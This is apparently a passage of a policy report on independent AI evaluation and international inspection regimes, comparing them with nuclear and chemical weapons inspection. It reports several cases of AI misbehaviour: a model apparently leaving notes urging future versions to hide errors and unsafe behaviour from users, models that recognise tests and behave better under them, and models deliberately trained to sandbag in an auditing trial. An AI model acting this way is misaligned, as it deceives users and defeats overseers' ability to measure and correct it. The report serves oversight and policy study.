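Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, as another evaluator raises a different problem. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company. Clubic adds that they should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.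 Accenture is large enough not to depend on any one client, but it has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic's business.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund such work, what evaluators should see or how they should report. Non-profits that fund their own evaluations avoid the conflict of interest, but they have far less money than the companies they examine.

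### OpenAI's narrower version

On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert human control. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and plans to test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like a service contract than an inspection.

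These assessors see much less than METR does at Anthropic. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal chat system and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff may speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

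Apollo can publish its conclusions. OpenAI has agreed not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it may remove confidential evidence that supports a conclusion. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's statement in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its work essential. The right lets outsiders notice when access has failed, which they could not do in METR's pilot, where companies could leave silently.

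Relations between evaluators and staff were already tense. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which reproduces a CNBC report, says that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees less willing to talk to evaluators, who rely on conversations to learn what documents leave out.

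Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the programme and considers the partners credible, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. The programme's terms support his conclusion. OpenAI answers that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The assessors had barely begun work by early December, so it is too soon to judge them by their findings.

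### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Among other things, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and leaves open how to pay the auditors, how much access to give them and whom they should report to.

OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Anthropic mentions the accord in announcing METR's access. Neither case shows that the accord alone secured access, because both companies had pledged embedded evaluators more than two weeks earlier. Google and Meta had also let METR examine their internal models months before signing.

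Any penalty for a company that neglects its audits would have to come from outside the accord. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, has opened an investigation of the industry, and California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and others. A company that publicly promised an audit and never held one might therefore run a legal risk. President Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Business Times. Such reports would inform officials of known failures without giving anyone access to look for others.

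### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest powers of any body in the table. The Act covers *general-purpose* models, which can perform many kinds of task, and places extra duties on developers of those that pose a *systemic risk*. A model is presumed to pose such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

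The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They work in stages:

1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through the model's software interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code.
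3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to a model is itself grounds for a fine.

A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model. Developers can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, but they cannot negotiate a veto over the evaluators the way a state can over individual IAEA inspectors.

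It is unclear how far the Commission had used these powers by December 2026. Outsiders might not hear about a request for documents, because the Act does not require the Commission to announce one and confidentiality rules protect what it receives. In the Act's first year, before the powers applied, the Commission's AI Office relied on cooperation with developers that had signed a voluntary code of practice. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act.

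The mandate applies only if a company offers its model in the EU. A developer could delay its European launch and use the model internally in California for months, and this period of internal use is what worries METR and Apollo most. The Commission also needs expertise as well as legal rights. It has to hire or appoint people who can judge a frontier model, and it competes for them with AISI, METR and the developers.

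### The international network and the UN panel

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The network has no treaty and no right to see any model, so each member can contribute only the access it has at home.

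The network's members have mainly worked together to compare testing methods. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and learned that small differences in set-up could change the scores. In the second, testers examined two models in ten languages. The models' safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and automated marking needed human checks. In a third exercise, in July 2025, testers examined how AI agents handled fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking, and again found that results depended on the test settings.

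The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, so nobody had to share privileged access. They resembled the seismologists' early trials for the test-ban network in this respect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI's free testing software, Inspect, also gives several national institutes a common tool. This makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's work, though a flaw in the software could mislead them all.

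The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the panel assesses existing research and summarises it for governments. It does not test models, and no company is required to admit it.

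### What evaluators have shown they can do

AI evaluators have their best record in finding weaknesses. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. These findings are unusually credible because the developer can repeat the attack, so false alarms should be rare.

The clearest published example of a repair dates from 2025, when OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. A skilled attacker who combined them with another attack could have taken over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

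In 2026, outside evaluation prompted a correction to a developer's safety case. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating AI research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, May 2026) reports that METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the argument, and asked more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report to reflect the updated review. The review affected what Anthropic told the public, which is a smaller achievement than delaying a release.

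AISI's largest published test of 2026 led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to urge organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The test's "Zero Energy" range simulates the hardened computer network of a company doing sensitive research. The testers gave each model a computer with access to the network but no password for its administrative domains, and told it to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

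The test distinguished older models from newer ones well, but AISI listed reasons not to apply the result directly to real companies. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and one of Windows' main protections was off. A misconfigured router also let a model impersonate computers inside the network, which gave it a better start than AISI had intended.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling". It is reasonable to think the models could achieve more with more money or human help. It is less certain that they would do as well against this network with a working router, because the faulty one made the task easier. The range took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, so AISI can no longer use it to tell which of two stronger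 models is better at completing the attack.

### The limits of measurement

Some faults in tests make models look weaker than they are. In 2024 OpenAI asked software developers to check a sample of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming problems. It discarded about 68% of the sample, mostly because the instructions were unclear or the automatic checks could reject correct solutions. OpenAI abandoned the cleaned-up set in 2026 after finding more faulty checks. In a test for dangerous skills, a check that rejects correct answers lowers the probability of detecting those skills, while an error like the one involving AISI's router can produce a false alarm.

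A test can also measure the wrong thing. In November 2026, Anthropic argued that how often a model refuses a single harmful request may reveal little about longer conversations, where a user can build up to the same request gradually.

Models that recognise tests create a problem that nuclear inspectors do not have, since measuring uranium does not change it. Apollo's research with OpenAI found that a model's awareness of evaluation affects its behaviour. The real figures for current models are unknown, but invented ones can show how this weakens testing. Suppose a test exposes a dangerous tendency 90% of the time unless the model recognises the test, and that the model recognises 60% of tests and behaves well in those. One test then has a 36% chance of exposing the tendency (0.9 × 0.4), and ten unrelated tests have about a 99% chance. But if all ten share a feature that gives them away,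 the model recognises either all of them or none, and the chance stays at about 40% however many more such tests the testers add.

Embedded evaluators can reduce this problem by examining records of ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. It is reassuring that OpenAI noticed the notes and published the finding, but this does not show how many similar cases its monitoring missed.

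AI evaluators have no established equivalent of the OPCW's proficiency tests. AISI and its partners published a trial of this kind, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, in December 2025. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform deliberately on certain tasks. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Further training on correct answers was the most promising way to bring out hidden skills, but it also improved some models that had not been trained to underperform, so it risked false alarms.

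That was a small trial with artificial cases, and methods may have improved since. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a November 2026 letter in which AISI warned the prime minister of "significant limitations" in current safety techniques. AISI added that it had no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

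## Proposals for international AI inspection

The European Commission can demand access to AI models that companies offer in the EU. No international body has a comparable right in the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based. People who want to change this disagree about where to begin. Some want testers to show that their methods work before inspection becomes compulsory. Others want a treaty first, so that the inspectorate builds its skills under a legal mandate. Still others would start with arrangements between two parties and leave a wider body for later.

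### Competence first

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would test the most capable models for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and deception. He modelled it on the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund the body, and independent experts would hold most seats on its board. According to TechCentral, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", any frontier model, whatever its country of origin, would have to pass them before deployment in the US market.

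None of the older inspection regimes fully followed this sequence from voluntary access to trust to duty. The reasoning is sound, because a compulsory test that doesn't work would hold up harmless models and let dangerous ones through. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued in June for a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

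Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes the strongest objection. He points out that bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force succeeded because non-compliance carried real penalties, and says that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion". Hassabis plans a penalty, the loss of the American market, but only for the compulsory stage. Before that stage could begin, someone would have to declare the tests good enough, and the companies paying for the body would have reason to delay that decision.

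Hassabis also did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. Losing the US market may matter little to a company that gives its model away, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Other governments would have no say in the body, and the US government could still act outside it. In June the US government had used export controls to make Anthropic disable two new models worldwide for two weeks.

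In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a slower and more international route. His International AI Agency would grow out of work governments had already begun. They would test frontier models, link their testing institutes in a network, agree on safeguards at summits, and monitor whether countries applied them. They would not try out audits and inspections of data centres until the fifth phase.

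Belfield proposes letting only countries with certified regulation import the most advanced AI chips, which would give states a reason to take part. Suppliers could enforce this because there are few of them. Many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The chip incentive would be weakest for China, where it matters most, because the United States already denies China the best chips and threatening to withhold them would change little. Offering to sell them might work, but the United States would have to give up an advantage it values. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build, and he accepts that they would make much less sense if frontier training stopped needing huge concentrations of chips.

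A more modest way to build competence is for American and Chinese researchers to develop verification methods together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as one of the more suitable subjects for cooperation and cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

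In November 2026 a team that included Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* through the Safe AI Forum (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They examine how governments could use oversight, technical proof and monitoring of infrastructure to turn broad goals into specific claims that outsiders can check. The team says the methods vary in maturity and need further testing with public authorities and companies. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, calling for replicable tests by third parties and records that reveal any tampering.

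The US and Chinese governments have gone less far. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the November talks to cover how to test advanced systems and warn each other about safety problems. An emergency mechanism he had discussed with his Chinese counterpart in September was not yet working. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using this dialogue to prepare verification measures, so that they are ready if the governments ever want them.

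RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that joint technical work could pass American know-how to China. Chinese researchers would probably discover most of it anyway, but even a lead of a few months could matter if progress speeds up. RAND considers it safer to discuss subjects such as risk management frameworks. The risk is smaller for a method of checking a data centre's records, which reveals little about how to train a better model, than for a good test for dangerous skills, which can show how to bring those skills out. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) nevertheless thinks approaches to such testing are among the most valuable things the two countries could share.

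### Mandate first

The most detailed treaty proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers believe that AI far more capable than humans could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the amount at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites.

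A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and nearly five years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore work unobserved, but it could not finish a prohibited run in a useful time unless it secretly linked many such groups of chips.

The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by two MIRI researchers, includes a draft treaty that would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Its council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who would have no veto. If a majority of the council approved a challenge inspection, the host would have to give access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving. In an emergency, the agency's head could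 change the computing thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Governments could block these inspections more easily than the OPCW's, which go ahead unless its council stops them. Under the draft treaty, eight of the council's 15 members would have to vote to start one. The inspected country would have to approve the inspectors. It could face at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council raised the limit. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes the numbers as best guesses and says governments might prefer to take smaller steps first.

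One reason to start with a treaty is that restraint by one country helps its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also expect verification to become harder as chips spread and training methods improve, so by the time instruments are perfect, it could be too late to use them. The IAEA's history gives some support for this order, since the agency had legal authority in 1957, before it had any inspectors.

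*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a milder treaty that would combine a new mandate with existing expertise. An international network of AI safety institutes would audit the models, security and company management of projects above a computing threshold. The network could pause a project if it judged the risks unacceptable, a power that the British and American institutes do not have today.

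On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious security incidents. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the signatories wanted developers to keep these systems cut off from outside networks at first, and argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Such a body would still need a right of entry to check whether companies were following the standards and reporting incidents honestly.

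Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. The signatories partly agree, since *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their description of some incidents as a lapse "in standard cybersecurity practices". But aviation and reactor inspectors also spend much of their time on ordinary failures, so LeCun's explanation is a weak argument against inspection. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said days before the letter that European law was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. But that law does not cover models that a company uses only internally in another country.

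The hardest objection to any of these treaties is political. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of Chinese commitments that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Scher and colleagues themselves say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Signing a treaty might not be enough either. Another contribution to the Uppsala research sprint, from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), concludes that domestic politics is the limiting factor, because someone at home has to be willing to bear the burden of keeping an agreement.

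### Bilateral arrangements first

Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments start with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate for later. By "bilateral" they mean one government and one company, but the bilateral agreements in their data were between two states that inspected each other. The data therefore give the recommendation little support. The practical case is better, because governments already have such arrangements with developers and can improve them without waiting for rivals.

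Such oversight cannot show the American and Chinese governments what is happening in each other's laboratories. Using the same Uppsala database, Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that bilateral exchanges will not be enough and that a multilateral treaty needs its own inspectorate. A global network would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud activity, and inspectors would visit when it detected something odd. A sufficiently unusual pattern would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

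This would deal with the reluctance that has kept challenge inspections unused for decades, but it would require a very low false alarm rate. If the network monitored 500 large data centres and each produced one false alarm every two years, inspectors would have to investigate 250 false alarms a year. Someone would soon have to decide which ones to ignore, and governments would argue over those decisions.

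AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese auditors work inside each other's leading laboratories to check that neither side is breaking an agreed slowdown. The auditors could use companies' existing monitoring of their own staff, such as screen recordings. This might detect violations well, but it would expose almost everything a rival wants to know. Even METR's staff generally cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models.

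### A US-Chinese agreement to declare large training runs

Requiring states to declare large training runs would be less ambitious than a halt. In War on the Rocks, Mark Daley of Canada's Western University considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation and let a joint secretariat monitor it. Neither would have to limit its AI development, and each would gain warning of what the other was doing. That warning is attractive only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly.

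Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which Belfield described in 2024 as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. At the speed assumed above, such a run would need about 2.9 million chip-days, for example 32,000 H100s for three months. The agreement would need different things at each step:

| Step | What competence supplies | What only a mandate supplies | What is not yet possible |
|---|---|---|---|
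| Declaration | A common way to count operations | A duty on companies to report, and on governments to pass reports on | A count that keeps tracking capability as methods improve |
| Chip counting | Comparison of factory, sales and electricity records | Access to those records in both countries | Proof that no hidden stock exists |
| Site visits | Inspectors who can recognise altered equipment | Entry at short notice, with agreed limits | Learning what chips compute just by looking at them |
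| Log checks | Tests of whether records match the work done | A duty to keep records and allow the tests | Checks that resist a determined state and protect its secrets |
| Finding | An estimate with stated error rates | An agreed standard of proof and someone to apply it | Reliable judgements on runs close to the threshold |
| Response | Early evidence | Agreed consequences | A guarantee that evidence arrives before the run ends |

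Even declaring training runs would be a problem, because neither the US nor the Chinese government gets the necessary information from its own companies. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China's government has broad power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no central testing institute. The US testing institute has an annual budget of only $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that even a hotline for AI incidents would first need domestic reporting rules, an agreed threshold and technical staff. Declarations of training runs would also need all three.

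Inspectors would then compare declarations with the number of chips in each country, much as they account for nuclear material. Small gaps matter in both cases. If a country had received three million H100s and inspectors could locate 98% of them, the missing 60,000 could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in about 48 days. Inspectors could account well for new chips because so few factories make them. Chips that companies bought or smuggled before the agreement would be harder to find, and inspectors would depend on electricity data, satellite images, informants and intelligence agencies.

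Inspectors visiting a site can count chips and look for undeclared wiring, but they cannot see a training run. Without special tools, a person standing beside a computer learns essentially nothing about its calculations, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). A visit may still reveal other information, such as how quickly a country can bring chips into use and which sites serve its military. Daley therefore wants the host to be able to verify what inspectors collect, keep and disclose. Iraq had no such protection when American technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's equipment.

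Checking the logs is the most technically difficult step. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three technical approaches:

- security features in the chips record what they run;
- devices on the network intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work;
- sensors measure power use and other physical signs, while separate trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work to see whether the results match.

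If these checks worked, inspectors would need few of them. Suppose a site uses 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for an undeclared run. Each randomly chosen chip has a 10% chance of belonging to the run, so checking 22 chips gives a 90% chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.9²²). If the check recognised the run on only half of the affected chips, inspectors would need to check 45 for the same 90% chance of detecting it. But a state that had learned to evade the check on one chip could probably evade it on all of them, so a larger sample would not help.

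Baker and colleagues think all three technical approaches will probably be open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. The Oxford report concludes, more optimistically, that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The two assessments are compatible because the Oxford estimate depends on investment that governments have not yet made. Some recent Nvidia chips can already prove facts about a computation without revealing its contents, but only on a limited scale and for work that is not very sensitive.

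Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology. A run on 32,000 chips involves many people, any of whom might report it. How well this works depends on how many of them know the purpose of the work, how loyal they are, and what legal protection they have. The draft treaty on the book's website would therefore ban retaliation and oblige governments to offer whistleblowers asylum.

Even with honest records, inspectors could have trouble deciding whether a run had crossed the threshold. If 50,000 H100s run for 60 days, they perform about 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations if they do useful work at 30% of their peak speed, and 1.3 × 10²⁶ at 50%. Inspectors might not be able to tell from the electricity bill which figure is right. They can report that uncertainty, but governments have to decide how much of it to tolerate. Opponents of the agreement could demand impossible certainty, as opponents of a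 nuclear test ban did when they stressed the most favourable conditions for hiding an explosion.

Timing may be the biggest obstacle to a useful response. In 1993, North Korea's refusal of a special inspection took 51 days to reach the Security Council. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29 days on 100,000 H100s, so it would be over before a similar case got that far. The developer could have copied the finished model by then, and no inspector could be sure of finding every copy. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenges, and penalties set in advance, such as stricter inspections or the loss of market access.

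Daley also warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Software that detects a hidden run in a stream of data can also work out a laboratory's schedule from the same data. A government that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand intrusive access. To slow this cycle, he suggests testing monitoring systems jointly before any treaty and measuring what they leak as well as what they detect.

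### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Lawfare argues for applying the IAEA's methods to AI because the agency checks whether states keep their commitments, whereas many other international scientific bodies only carry out or assess research. But inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and there is no equivalent unit for what an AI model can do. Computation can be counted, but it is only a rough guide to capability. A trained model can also become more capable by spending longer on each problem, without a new training run to declare.

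Nuclear inspectors use a proxy too, since a state's plutonium shows what it could build but not what it intends to build. Inspectors can likewise use a computing threshold to select models for testing, even though it doesn't measure how dangerous they are. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes very little, while the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. If better methods halved that computation every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in three years, which 4,000 H100s could perform in three months. The threshold would have to fall too, and each reduction would bring more companies under inspection, including some with smaller data centres that are easier to hide.

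Testing the model directly would avoid the proxy, but models can recognise tests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem. For now, it is best to begin with rules about chips and training runs, which inspectors can check without relying on how a model behaves.

Protecting AI developers' trade secrets is a less unusual problem. Safeguards agreements eased such fears in West Germany and Japan by limiting where inspectors could go, and chemical companies accepted inspections under similar protection. But unlike a reactor, a model's weights can be stolen by copying them, without removing any equipment. AI inspections would therefore need much stronger technical protection for secrets, which is the part of the technology that remains unproven.

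Very few countries have companies that train frontier models. This makes inspection cheaper, since Belfield counts only five to ten large companies that matter, but it makes a general treaty harder to negotiate, because most members would vote on inspections they would never have to host. The NPT could exempt the five recognised nuclear powers and still achieve much of its purpose, whereas an AI agreement that exempted the United States and China would not cover most frontier AI development.

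Inspection methods would also become outdated quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Inspectors would be hard to keep. By the same researchers' figures, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could pay industry salaries and borrow staff, as America's nuclear operators do, but borrowed staff would soon return to the companies they had inspected or to those companies' rivals.

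*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, by one of the people behind the draft treaty, offers a different kind of reply. It argues that states should have less reason to cheat than they do with nuclear weapons, because a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, while an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its owner too. This holds only for governments that share that view of the danger. A government that expected to control the system might cheat because it would see a decisive advantage in being first.

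### The conditions for compulsory inspection

Nuclear, aviation, shipping and financial inspections became compulsory under somewhat different conditions. AI meets few of them so far:

| Condition | Does AI meet it? | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary record | Partly | Outside bodies have tested many models, but no international body has a record of checking chips or data centres |
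| Standard agreed beforehand | No | The EU has its own law, but the United States and China share no rule that inspectors could check |
| Cost of staying out | In the EU only | A developer can lose the European market, but neither Washington nor Beijing would lose anything by refusing inspectors |
| Reciprocity among powerful states | No | Neither country admits the other's inspectors to its AI companies |
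| Confidentiality | Partly | Contracts protect secrets at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has tried this between rival states |
| Triggering event | Yes, with limited effect | The break-in at Hugging Face added to calls for oversight but produced no duty to admit inspectors |

AI inspection lacks an agreed standard, which aviation and shipping auditors had from the start. This is the easiest gap for researchers to work on, and the joint American and Chinese work is a first step. Even without a treaty, researchers could define a training run, decide how to count its operations and test rival methods on an ordinary data centre.

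A penalty for staying out is harder to create. Control of advanced chips gives the United States leverage over most countries, much as control of reactor fuel once did, but that leverage cannot make the United States itself accept inspectors. China has its own chip industry and has lived with export controls for years. In a bilateral agreement, the only immediate consequence of refusing inspectors might be that the other side stopped admitting them too. The risk of losing access in this way helped keep American inspectors at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors in Utah, but each government had first decided that it wanted to see inside the other's factory.
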